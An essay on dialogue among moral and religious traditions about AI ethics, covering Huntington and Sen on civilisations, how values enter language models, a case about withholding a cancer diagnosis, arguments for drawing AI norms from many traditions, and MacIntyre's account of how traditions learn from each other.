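# Dialogue between civilisations on AI ethics: mutual learning among traditions and its limits

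## Traditions, civilisations and kinds of agreement

Dialogue between civilisations on AI ethics is a loose name for attempts to use conversation among the world's moral and religious traditions to settle how artificial intelligence should behave and how people should use it. Governments, United Nations agencies, universities, churches and AI companies have all organised such conversations. The organisers usually want norms that people in very different societies can accept. Many also hope for mutual learning, in which each side changes or enriches its own view for reasons it can accept by its own standards. Agreement and learning can each happen without the other, as when delegates sign a common text but learn nothing, or when two scholars learn a good deal from each other but still don't agree on a single rule.

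A tradition is a body of thought and practice about how to live, which its members hand down and argue over. Confucianism, Islam and liberalism are all traditions in this sense. Confucians, for example, have disputed for over two thousand years whether people are good by nature, and Sunni Muslims follow four main schools of law. People also draw on more than one tradition. A doctor in Nanjing may think like a Confucian about her parents and like a liberal about her patients' right to decide.

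Civilisation is a broader and more disputed term. It usually means a very large cultural grouping whose members supposedly share a history and an outlook. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1993), in *The Clash of Civilizations?*, defined it as "the broadest level of cultural identity people have" short of being human. He expected seven or eight civilisations to shape world politics: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and "possibly African". The list is odd because it mixes religions, a philosophy, a single country and a continent. Huntington granted that civilisations blend and overlap, and that their boundaries move as people redefine themselves, but he held that the lines between them are real.

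*A World Not Neatly Divided*, by the economist Amartya Sen (2001), argues that sorting people into civilisations is already a mistake, whether or not those civilisations clash. Calling India a Hindu civilisation overlooks one of the largest Muslim populations in the world. The label "the Islamic world" hides differences too. Two Muslim emperors ruled India within a century of each other; Akbar proclaimed that anyone might change religion freely, while Aurangzeb taxed non-Muslims and tried to convert Hindus. If Islam had a single view of tolerance, only one of them could count as a true Muslim. Tolerance was not exclusive to the West either, since the Inquisition was still at work in Europe when Akbar was issuing his proclamations in the 1590s.

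In AI ethics, a phrase such as "the Islamic view of AI" hides a choice about which Muslims to ask. The word "tradition" does not remove that problem, but it at least allows for argument among a tradition's members.

### Dialogue before AI

The modern idea of a dialogue between civilisations took shape in the 1990s, and its first landmark was religious. The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng had called on religious leaders to proclaim an ethical consensus. In February 1992, according to the Global Ethic Foundation's *Global Ethic Standards*, the director of the Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith gathering due to meet in Chicago the next year, travelled to Tübingen and asked him to draft one. Nearly 200 scholars contributed and 143 religious leaders signed, according to the introduction to Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993). But Hinduism Today's own *Toward a Global Ethic*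 (1993) reported that the assembled leaders did not accept the draft "as is" and wanted a part in writing it, and that the text went out as an initial declaration.

The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993) demands humane treatment for every human being and endorses the Golden Rule. It draws four old directives from that rule, against killing, stealing, lying and sexual immorality. The Parliament added a fifth, on care for the Earth, in 2018. The signatories affirmed the norms "each on the basis of our own religious or ethical grounds", without trying to reconcile their theologies. The Declaration leaves most of the hard cases to others. It concedes that consensus would be difficult on many disputed questions, including some in bioethics, and encourages doctors, scientists and other professions to write their own codes.

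In an essay published that same summer, Huntington predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would run between civilisations, partly because cultural differences are harder to compromise over than political or economic ones. The essay has reached a very large audience. The political scientist Paul Musgrave, without endorsing it, cited a database of university reading lists in which "Clash" appeared 4,317 times, slightly more than *Hamlet*.

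Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, proposed a dialogue among civilisations as a diplomatic reply to the clash thesis. On 4 November 1998 the UN General Assembly proclaimed 2001 the Year of Dialogue among Civilizations, without a vote. Many delegates rejected the clash thesis during the debate (United Nations, 1998), but they disagreed about universal standards, and that disagreement persists. Austria, speaking for the European Union, wanted the dialogue to stay within universally valid legal norms. India warned against universal solutions based on the preferences of one segment of humanity. The delegate of the Solomon Islands asked whether certain elites would do all the talking, and what recognition smaller cultures would get within the large civilisations that contain them.

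The attacks of 11 September overshadowed the end of the Year. The United Nations' *Assembly Proclaims Agenda for Dialogue Among Civilizations* (2001) describes a dialogue "between and within civilizations" that includes everyone and starts from a shared wish to learn. The words "and within" partly address Sen's point about internal diversity. The proposed activities were expert visits, conferences, arts festivals and sports competitions, which may well build goodwill but provide no way to tell whether anyone has learned anything.

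Sen argues in *What clash of civilizations?* that programmes of dialogue share a flaw with the clash-of-civilisations theory they oppose, because they too reduce many-sided people to a single dimension. They also strengthen religious authority, he says, by making clerics the official spokesmen for millions of people who may disagree with them profoundly. This criticism concerns who is invited to take part, so more courteous discussion will not answer it.

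States still sponsor such meetings, China most prominently through its Global Civilization Initiative. In April 2025 Malaysia's prime minister hosted a Confucian-Islamic symposium in Kuala Lumpur. The Asia-Europe Institute's *On The Value Of An Islam-Confucian Dialogue* describes one exchange there, which compared the Confucian thinker Xunzi with the North African historian Ibn Khaldun on what holds a community together, with "mutual improvement" as an explicit aim. Xunzi's answer was ritual and music, and Ibn Khaldun's was the solidarity that hardship breeds. The speakers used each answer to fill a gap in the other. They also allowed that Huntington may not have been entirely wrong, and they united against the "hyper-individualist society" of American capitalism, which shows that a dialogue between two traditions can also be an alliance against a third.

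### How values enter an AI system

Alignment is AI developers' term for making an AI system act on the intended goals and values. The definition does not specify whose intentions count, and the traditions bear on that question. Knowing where a system's values come from helps show what a dialogue could change.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, gets its values first from data. It learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing, and it absorbs moral habits along with the grammar. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) posed as users from ten countries and put ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, to three leading models of early 2026. Other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and he compared the scores with each country's answers to the World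 Values Survey. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice more collectivist than its survey answers, perhaps because the training text carries an old stereotype of the Japanese.

The size of these gaps calls for some caution, because the two scoring models agreed only moderately and the benchmark for the arranged-marriage dilemma was a survey question about divorce, not arranged marriage. The study also measured only the models' outputs, so the explanation that training data caused the gaps is an inference. But the lean towards individualism appeared in eight of the ten dilemmas and in all three models, which makes it hard to dismiss.

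Developers then train the model further by rewarding some answers over others, increasingly on the basis of written guidelines. Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, calls its document a constitution. It sets out the values and conduct the company trains the model to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. They want Claude to hold high standards of honesty and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", a view most liberals would recognise as their own. Anthropic can add narrower guidelines, for instance on medical advice. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, combines background values with explicit rules. The company has revised it since 2024, partly in response to public feedback.

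Law is the remaining source. Under China's Civil Code, for example, doctors seek consent from a patient's close relatives when explaining matters to the patient is impossible or inappropriate. A developer that sells an AI medical assistant to Chinese hospitals has to take that rule into account, whatever its own guidelines contain.

A dialogue on AI ethics can influence some of these sources more easily than others. The mass of existing text is very hard to change, and laws change slowly, country by country. A company's guidelines are easier to change, because a small group of people can rewrite a paragraph and the change can reach users across the world with the next model. That makes the guidelines an attractive target for anyone who wants a tradition to have influence, and it gives the people who draft them a great deal of power over what each tradition's contribution becomes.

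### A diagnosis, and four kinds of agreement

Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant. An elderly woman has terminal cancer, and her children ask that the assistant not tell her. She then asks it whether her illness is serious.

Families often ask human doctors not to inform the patient. *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives' Point of View* (Kıraç Utku and Şengür, 2025) found that 67 of 100 family caregivers in a Turkish palliative care unit preferred that the patient not be informed. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* (2026), palliative physicians named such requests as their most frequent source of moral conflict.

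The evidence only partly supports reading the case as Western autonomy against Asian family values, because much of the disagreement is within China, within hospitals and within families. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 90% of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while roughly half of the relatives (between a third and two thirds) chose to conceal it. In a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 70.5% favoured telling the patient directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family in practice. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* (2025) summarises a comparison of American and Japanese doctors who treat children with cancer. It found a real difference, with 16.3% of the Japanese doctors willing to defer to the family against 6.9% of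 the Americans, but they were a minority in both groups.

Hu and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives, who rarely saw a simple choice between telling the patient the truth and hiding it. Many told the patient in stages, as treatment went well or as the patient grew suspicious. One father went quiet after searching his symptoms online. Such a patient would now turn to an AI assistant, which may have to answer before the family has decided what to tell him.

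If people from several traditions meet and write a rule for the assistant, their success could mean four different things.

People from different traditions might accept the same norm for the same reasons. For example, they might all believe that the truth about a person's body belongs to that person, and so agree that an AI assistant must answer a patient honestly when she asks about her condition. Their shared reason also settles cases that nobody discussed. If another patient asks not to know, the same reason makes that her decision.

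Or they might accept the same norm for different reasons, each drawn from their own tradition. They could agree, for example, that the assistant should ask every patient, before any results arrive, how much they want to know and who else should be told. A liberal can accept this rule because it respects the patient's choice. A Confucian can accept it because a good son or daughter serves the parent's actual wishes, and because the parent remains free to let the family decide. The signatories in Chicago had this sort of agreement in mind, and the American philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is one form of it. Its weakness is that the two may still disagree about cases the rule does not cover. If the woman fell ill before anyone could ask her, the liberal may want her told and the Confucian may want her eldest daughter to decide, and their agreement would not settle which to do.

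Agreement in words only is harder to spot. The parties accept the same sentence but understand it to require different things. Few people would probably object to "The assistant must not lie". Yet one of Hu and colleagues' interviewees told her mother that she had a lump in her stomach and would recover after surgery, and another family described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. Some people who accept the sentence would call these statements lies, while others would call them kindness and be shocked at the accusation. Human institutions can leave this ambiguity unresolved for decades because each doctor quietly applies a private reading. A developer is less able to do so, because the assistant will give some reply when the woman asks her question, and whoever trains it will have chosen a reading, knowingly or not.

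The last possibility is a bargain, in which the parties accept a norm because it serves their interests for now, whatever they think of its merits. Chinese public insurance covers only part of the cost of major diseases, as the magazine Sixth Tone has pointed out, and relatives who help to pay tend to feel entitled to decide. Doctors often want to avoid conflict with the family. So the hospital and the children might settle on an assistant that refers every question about prognosis to the doctor until after surgery. If insurance began to cover the full bill, the children would lose much of their leverage and the rule might not survive. The woman takes no part in this negotiation, and Zhai (2025), writing about Chinese medical decisions, warns that close relatives do not always have the patient's best interests in mind.

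All four can look identical on paper, with the same signatures under the same sentence. To tell them apart, one has to ask the signatories what the assistant should reply to the woman tonight, why they accept the rule, and whether they would keep it if it began to work against their interests.

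## Arguments for basing AI norms on many traditions

People who want AI norms to draw on many traditions have several different reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. Quartz's *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI* cites, within a page, the dominance of Western theories, the global spread of AI, and the fact that Kantians, followers of Japan's Shinto religion and believers in ubuntu (the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other persons) all praise honesty. Leaving most of the world's traditions out of AI ethics could be unfair, ignorant, ineffective or reckless. These are separate complaints, and a developer who addressed one might still face the others.

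### Fairness

The fairness argument owes its best-known form to Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI may well affect people everywhere, and developers can't easily split it into a separate version for each society.
2. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, and evidence and argument alone won't bring them to agree.
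3. Building AI around one moral doctrine therefore means imposing that doctrine on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this can become a form of domination.
4. So developers should look for principles that people with different outlooks can endorse, and should use a fair process to find them.

These arguments would hold even if somebody had discovered the true moral theory. She would have no reliable way of convincing everyone else, so she would still be imposing it. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point in his 2026 encyclical on AI, warning that improving the morals of AI will not suffice if only a handful of people decide what those morals are. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, takes this warning to mean that alignment is insufficient even where the techniques work.

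Gabriel considers three ways of finding the principles. The first is to look for an existing overlapping consensus. His main candidate is human rights, which people defend on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. The second is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel guesses that they would ask for safe AI and some human control, and perhaps for a guarantee that the worst-off benefit. The third is to add up individual views, or to let people debate and vote. Only the search for a consensus has much to do with traditions. People behind the veil don't know which tradition they belong to, and the third method counts the views of individuals, whatever their tradition. The fairness argument therefore rules out government by one tradition, but a dialogue among many needs a further argument.

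His later work puts more weight on justification. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise the popular idea that AI should simply be helpful, honest and harmless. They think it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that it ignores the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects. A developer who wants the hospital assistant to be helpful, for example, still has to decide whether it should help the children who want the diagnosis hidden or the mother who asks about it.

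Gabriel's premise that people are free and equal, which he states only in passing, is the most open to attack. Many traditions have denied it. A critic can therefore say that the fairness argument imposes liberalism while claiming to impose nothing, and Gabriel does set limits of this kind. He rejects what he calls naive cultural relativism, and he would constrain AI against oppressive practices even in societies where they are popular.

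But someone can object to foreign rule without believing in equality. A cleric who thinks that clergy should guide the laity still has grounds to object if a company in California decides what his congregation hears about God, but his objection doesn't commit him to consulting the congregation. So the argument is less neutral than it looks, though it can at least partly persuade people who are not liberals.

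Competence also matters, since the people whom AI affects may not be the best judges of what it should do. Baum and Steingrüber (2025) compare rule by stakeholders with deference to moral experts in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. According to a summary by CERTAIN, a research centre, they conclude that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually assume, and that neither approach is good enough alone. They propose combining expert judgement with public participation, with institutional safeguards to prevent anyone from monopolising the decision. This seems a sensible correction to the fairness argument, which still counts against unaccountable choice but gives weaker support for letting participants settle everything.

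### Knowledge

The knowledge argument is that drawing on many traditions helps to get AI norms right. Thinkers in each tradition have concentrated on some parts of moral life and neglected others, including some that matter for AI. People shaped by one tradition can learn about these neglected parts from another, so a developer who reads only Kant and Mill will miss things she needs.

In *Technology and the Virtues* (2017), a reply to critics of her 2016 book of the same name, the philosopher Shannon Vallor gives two examples. Aristotle took relatively little interest in the ethics of family life, and Confucian thought corrects him. He was also "damnably inattentive" to suffering and vulnerability, which Buddhists train themselves to notice. Vallor thinks this attention matters more as technology makes people and other living things more dependent on one another and easier to harm. The Confucian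 correction bears directly on the hospital case, because Confucians have argued for centuries over what a daughter owes a dying mother. A designer who started from Aristotle would have much less to work with.

From the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions Vallor assembled a common account of how people become good. It has seven elements:

- forming moral habits
- understanding one's relationships
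- examining oneself
- directing one's own moral development
- noticing what matters morally in a situation
- judging well what to do
- extending concern to others in the right way.

She added twelve virtues, including honesty, care, humility and "technomoral wisdom". She chose only three traditions because one book could not cover them all, and she calls the result a proof of concept.

Venegas Obando (2025), in *The Polymathics of AI Ethics*, borrows a simpler illustration from Bryan Van Norden, a scholar of Chinese philosophy, in which someone finds a lost wallet and returns it. For Kant, the act has moral worth only if she did it out of respect for the moral law. For the Confucian Mengzi, it should come from compassion for the owner and disdain for theft. For the Daoist classic the *Daodejing*, the truly virtuous person returns the wallet because keeping it never crosses her mind. Venegas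 Obando expects such differences to produce measurably different behaviour in AI models, but this example hardly supports that, since all three people return the wallet. It does show that the traditions disagree about what good character is, which could matter to a developer deciding whether to train a model on rules or on examples of good conduct.

The doubtful step is the claim that ideas remain intact when they move from one tradition to another. In *Finding a place for buddhism in the ethics of the future*, the Buddhism scholar Emily McRae (2018) raised this doubt about Vallor's book. She welcomed its inclusion of Buddhist ethics, which philosophers of virtue rarely discuss. But, as Vallor reports the exchange, she asked whether the Buddhist material was more than decoration on an Aristotelian framework. Buddhists deny that there is an enduring self, for example, so what would it mean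 for them to build up a character?

Vallor answers that her account needs only the belief that practice gradually changes what sort of person you are, which few practising Buddhists would dispute. She looks for "resonances", ideas close enough for a useful conversation, and doesn't claim that the concepts match. If inexact matches taught us nothing, she points out, speakers of different native languages could hardly communicate. Vallor also accepted McRae's suggestion that she make more of *bodhicitta*, the Mahayana Buddhist resolve to seek awakening for the sake of all beings, as a firmer basis for care and moral attention. This exchange is arguably better evidence for the knowledge argument than the list of twelve virtues, because a specialist brought in a concept that Vallor had barely used and both could say what it would improve.

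It is less clear how much such learning can do for AI. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Technology and the Virtues* praises the book but finds its framework "highly abstract", with most of the content still to be settled. Vallor concedes that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like as a virtue. The reviewer thinks a shared vocabulary for discussing virtue is within reach but a shared global ethic is not. If so, the knowledge argument gives developers ideas to try, but someone still has to turn them into instructions.

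### Effectiveness

A more practical argument is that norms do little good unless people follow them, and people are more likely to follow norms they recognise as their own. For much of humanity, those are norms they can connect with a religion or a moral tradition. AI norms rooted in many traditions should therefore work better than norms from only one.

Philosophers of AI tend to assume that AI norms should be based on many traditions more than they defend this view. Gabriel comes closest to defending it. He wants principles to be stable, so that people keep endorsing them after seeing them in practice, and he argues that actively endorsing principles, for example by vote, makes them binding in a way that good reasons alone do not. He also notes that human rights, which people support on many different grounds, have had some success in curbing state violence.

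A weakness of this argument is that people may recognise a norm without acting on it. The Nanjing medical staff said they preferred to inform patients, but they habitually deferred to families. Courts, treaties and outside pressure may explain the record of human rights just as well as their many foundations do.

The claim that authoritarian government suited Asian values and produced growth was popular in the 1990s, and its best-known defender was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister. In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen (1997) objected that Lee's evidence was very selective, since Singapore and South Korea had grown fast under relatively authoritarian governments, but democratic Botswana had too. To show that an AI norm works because it fits the local culture, one would likewise have to compare it with norms that don't fit.

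AI also changes what compliance means, because a developer can train a model to follow a norm that none of its users have heard of. Defenders can reply that people still decide whether to trust the assistant, and that hospitals decide whether to install it. This is plausible, and it probably matters a good deal for whether a system gets used, but it is a weaker claim than the original one. The argument also remains the least tested of the four.

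### Caution

Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. Each leading Western theory has implications that almost nobody can accept, or else leaves too much open. People in the past accepted grave injustices as normal, and we may be doing the same, so he warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. Scale is a further reason for caution. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, recall an old concern that technology can "lock in" particular values and relationships of authority. A doctor with a mistaken view of what patients should know harms her own patients, but the same mistake in a widely used model reaches patients everywhere, and their children may grow up thinking of it as common sense.

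*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) warns that if one way of thinking dominates AI while other bodies of knowledge disappear from view, the result could resemble that of German scientific forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees at precise intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the new forests were more vulnerable to storms and disease, the soil degraded, and the trees began to die. The damage became visible only after several generations.

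Whether adding traditions removes errors depends on whether the traditions go wrong independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three traditions has a 20% chance of being wrong about some question. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but it can stay close to 20% if the errors share a cause. Moral errors often have shared causes. Men wrote most of the classic texts, and many of these men lived in societies that took slavery for granted. A consensus among traditions built on these texts could preserve the mistakes we should guard against, and give them more authority than any one tradition could.

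The better reply is to abandon blending. Venegas Obando suggests replacing one permanent model with a changing group of models that have different perspectives, so that people can compare them and notice when one goes wrong. Variety and the ability to change course are then the cautious choice. This is in tension with the fairness argument, whose defenders want principles that the whole world can share. Gabriel takes both concerns seriously, asking for principles that are stable over time and a process that can cope with widespread moral error.

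### Traditions or individuals

At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, several official delegations stressed the difference between Asian and Western values, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Sen replied in the same 1997 lecture that no set of values distinguishes Asians, about 60% of humanity, from everyone else. In Japan alone, an almanac counted 112 million of the 124 million people as Shintoists and 93 million as Buddhists, with many people practising both.

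Even Confucius's teaching offers little support for obedience to the state. When a disciple asked him how to serve a prince, he advised telling the prince the truth even if it gave offence. He also held that an upright son covers up for a father who has stolen a sheep. Loyalty to family and obedience to the state, the two supposed pillars of Asian values, can conflict.

Sen's history leads to an objection to the whole programme. If the claims that matter belong to individuals, a norm that satisfies a tradition's official spokesmen may still wrong its members. For example, a young woman might ask an AI assistant how to refuse a marriage her parents have arranged. If the developer has agreed to respect "her tradition" as her father or her government describes it, she is worse off because of the dialogue. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has raised a related worry about AI ethics, that culture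 can serve as an excuse.

The fairness argument still holds against this objection, but it needs amending. Gabriel's premises are about persons, so traditions should count because people care about them, and only to the extent that they do. The effectiveness argument holds only if developers find out what ordinary members of a tradition recognise as their own, which they can't do by asking a minister or a bishop. The other two arguments are hardly affected. A Buddhist insight into suffering is no less true if few Buddhists act on it, and a developer can worry about entrenched errors without deciding who speaks for each tradition.

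### Choosing among the teachings

Traditions also contain much that nobody should want in an AI system. Sen separates two parts of the modern idea of freedom: that freedom is valuable for those who count, and that everyone counts. Aristotle defended the value of freedom but excluded women and slaves. The Indian emperor Ashoka, in the third century BC, demanded tolerance for everyone, including the "forest people" outside settled society. Anyone who accepts Ashoka's tolerance and rejects Aristotle's exclusions is applying a standard, and that standard needs a source.

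Vallor addresses this directly. She says that each of her three traditions includes commitments that are "simply wrong". When the philosopher Howard Curzer objected that Aristotle had no notion of extending moral concern outwards, she answered that, if so, it was "so much the worse for Aristotle". She needs a basis for such judgements. If it is modern liberalism, then her norms ultimately rest on liberalism, and McRae's question about ornament arises again. If it is a standard above every tradition, she would have to say what it is and persuade adherents of those traditions to accept it.

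There is a middle way, which Rawls made famous. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes moral reasoning as adjusting judgements about cases, general principles and background theories to fit one another, with none as the foundation for the rest. Modern Aristotelians reason like this when they reject Aristotle's views on women and slavery but keep much of his account of virtue. On this view, the standard comes from many sources and changes as people use it. People who begin with very different judgements may still disagree widely at the end. *Justice After Identity* calls for a procedure that can tell legitimate pluralism from preventable harm, and the cases of the arranged marriage and the hidden diagnosis show how hard it would be to design one.

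This objection defeats the effectiveness argument as a guide to which norms are good, since people can easily recognise an old hierarchy as their own. It also seriously weakens the knowledge argument, because one must already be able to tell an insight from an error to say that Confucians saw something Aristotle missed. The knowledge argument still holds in particular cases where people can explain what an idea adds.

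The argument from fairness is stronger because it includes a test. If developers must justify a norm to everyone it affects, then a norm that subordinates women passes only if those women could accept it. This test is egalitarian, and its defenders should admit that. The argument from caution still holds, and it also applies to the people choosing the norms, since their own standard may be mistaken.

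### Where a norm comes from

A value's origin doesn't determine whether it is sound, though critics often complain that AI systems have "Western" values as though that were enough to condemn them. The gap that Jeripity Venkata measured between the models' advice and Nigerian survey answers doesn't by itself show that the advice was bad. A norm also isn't sound just because Confucians or Muslims thought of it first. In a 1998 piece for Rediff, an Indian news site, Sen praised the West's development of human rights but disputed that their "proximate origin" there made them quintessentially Western. He cites the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who found no clear statement of individual liberty in the ancient West.

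Schmer-Galunder's own method relies on the view that a bad origin does not discredit an idea. She admits that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration. She still uses seven anthropological concepts to criticise AI, because she thinks that a century of reckoning with those failures has made the concepts useful.

The knowledge argument still holds, though its defenders can no longer cite a norm's non-Western origin as a reason to adopt it. The fairness argument also holds, because a correct norm can still be imposed on people. So does the effectiveness argument, because people may reject a good norm that seems foreign, and developers have to deal with that whether or not the rejection is justified. For the caution argument, origin still matters as evidence. If all of a model's values come from one place, its errors may well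 have a common cause, and auditors can look for it there.

### Including people and studying ideas

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine three ways of giving AI its values: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions. They argue that, where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the AI's answers are correct or gives those answers enough political legitimacy. A developer could fix one of these problems without fixing the other. The fairness argument supports including people from many traditions, while the knowledge argument supports studying the ideas of those traditions.

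Learning from a tradition is different from including its people in decisions. A company could hire the best scholars of Mengzi and use everything they teach it, but still be imposing its choices because it never consulted anyone in China. It could also hold a fair meeting with a delegate from every country at which nobody learned anything, because the delegates had all read the same policy papers. Existing codes of AI ethics do poorly even on inclusion. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis of 84 codes, which found that much the same five principles recurred but that few contributions came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

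In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) argues that cultures should be co-authors of AI ethics. He thinks moral insight emerges in the encounter between them, so leaving people out also means losing ideas. He cites a database of over 100 AI ethics frameworks from around the world, which share themes such as fairness and transparency. But some of this similarity may come from copying, and Younas himself notes that many frameworks echo one another. His more interesting evidence is a comparison of stories about powerful non-human beings, whose arrival many traditions treat as a moral test rather than a catastrophe. However, he draws this comparison from the scholarly literature, which suggests that study can produce insights without an encounter between cultures.

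Meetings sometimes help. McRae's suggestion about *bodhicitta* came out of a session at a philosophy conference in Kansas City in March 2017, and Vallor might not have arrived at it alone. It took someone who knew Buddhist ethics well enough to see what was missing, but that person didn't have to represent the world's Buddhists, and nobody at the session did.

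## What it means for one tradition to learn from another

In Kansas City, Vallor encountered a Buddhist concept that improved her theory by her own standards, so she learned something. If no Buddhist learned anything from her, the learning went only one way. Learning is mutual only if someone on each side thinks differently afterwards. That person's reason for changing their mind must concern the merits of the view, not the consequences of disagreeing, and it must count as a reason by standards they already hold, since otherwise they are only deferring to someone else. Strictly speaking, only people learn, and a tradition changes only when those who have learned persuade other members.

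Translation, representation, borrowed vocabulary and bargaining all happen at conferences, and all can be mistaken for mutual learning. Suppose the company that makes the hospital assistant consults a Confucian scholar, who explains that *xiao* means a child's devotion to parents. The designers need this translation, but they can understand it perfectly and change nothing. The company could give her a seat on its ethics board, but her colleagues could outvote her every time without reconsidering anything. It could also write in its guidelines that the assistant should show *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, usually translated as humaneness or benevolence. If the designers could delete the word without altering a single instruction, they have learned nothing from it. Adopting a family-first rule to win contracts with Chinese hospitals would be a bargain.

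Merging is harder to distinguish from learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy*, some philosophers who work across Chinese and Western thought now ask whether they belong to several traditions at once, or to hybrid ones. A hybrid can result from learning, but it can also result from compromise. And a Confucian and a liberal can learn a great deal from each other while each keeps their own tradition.

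The hardest condition to meet is that the reason must count by the learner's own standards. If Confucians and liberals disagree about what makes a reason good, it's not obvious how either could give the other a reason that meets this condition.

### MacIntyre on how a tradition can lose an argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre worked on this problem for about forty years. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he denied that anyone can judge between traditions from a neutral standpoint. As Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, MacIntyre thought that people learn to reason inside a tradition whose members have worked out their own tests of a good argument, so there are "rationalities rather than rationality".

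This sounds like relativism, but MacIntyre rejected relativism because he thought that a tradition could fail its own tests. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. People in a tradition meet a problem that they can't solve by methods and standards they themselves accept. They begin to doubt their own judgement. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis.
2. Some of them learn a rival tradition from within, as a "second first language". They become like a migrant who grew up in one community and now belongs to another, and who understands things in each language that she can't translate into the other.
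3. They find that the rival tradition offers a solution, and also a better explanation of why their own tradition kept failing at this point.
4. They then have reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is superior on this matter, and perhaps to change sides.

*MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes such a conversion as "a movement toward greater intelligibility", not an irrational choice. A crisis can also end without conversion. Lutz says this requires people to solve the problem, explain why their old account was open to this failure, and show how both the solution and the explanation fit into the longer story of their tradition.

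Learning differs from merely switching opinions because it includes an explanation of why the earlier view failed. MacIntyre illustrates this with Jane Austen's Emma, who sees that she was wrong and moves straight to a new certainty, and Hamlet, who realises that his next certainty may fail too. MacIntyre thought that most philosophers had been like Emma, and that nobody can ever justifiably claim to have the final truth.

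In 1991 MacIntyre applied the theory to Confucians and Aristotelians, in an essay that Sim (2007) summarises in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*. The two traditions agree about some virtues, but MacIntyre holds that they are incommensurable, meaning that they share no neutral standard for judging between them. Suppose someone gives a present with one hand and doesn't bow. A Confucian sees a breach of *li*, or ritual propriety, so the act isn't truly generous and the giver falls short of *ren*. MacIntyre says that this fault is "invisible to the Aristotelian", who has no word for *li*. An Aristotelian, in turn, may see that an act offends against the proper order of the soul in a citizen of a *polis*, the Greek city-state. The Confucian misses that fault because he has no word for the soul or the city in Aristotle's sense.

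Each virtue takes its meaning from a larger theory about what people are and how they should live together. *Virtue Ethics in the Analects* (2013) therefore warns against comparing Confucius with Aristotle using a "laundry list" of virtues. The same warning applies to Vallor's list of twelve.

To refute a Confucian, an Aristotelian has to show that Confucians fail at something they care about, not just that they ignore the *polis*. MacIntyre later tried to do this. Wang (2017), in *From the Principle of Rational Autonomy to the Virtuosity of Empathetic Embodiment*, reports MacIntyre's argument that Confucians now need a concept of rights, for two reasons. First, modern states divide resources among competing interests rather than pursuing a common good, so individuals need protection they can enforce. Second, Confucians believe in everyone's moral development, yet Confucian societies kept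 women and workers in hierarchies that hindered it. The second reason has the form MacIntyre's theory requires, because it appeals to a Confucian ideal.

Wang replies that Confucianism existed alongside oppression without endorsing it, just as flu persists alongside vaccines meant to prevent it. He adds that moral education in ancient China happened largely through ritual and daily life, so a lack of schooling doesn't prove that people lacked moral development. The vaccine comparison is weaker than he thinks, because a vaccine that had failed for two thousand years would need explaining, and MacIntyre is asking for roughly that kind of explanation from Confucians. But Wang grants that a Confucian concept of rights would be useful today, and that Confucians can learn from liberal institutions about the advancement of women. He seems to have accepted part of the criticism for Confucian reasons,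 while rejecting the historical claims that came with it.

Wang also objects to the form of the debate. MacIntyre and most Western philosophers judge a dialogue by its rational arguments, whereas Confucians, according to Wang, persuade by personal example and sympathetic response. A conference of position papers may therefore favour the Western side. Wang makes this objection in a closely argued journal article, though, so rational argument can't be entirely foreign to him.

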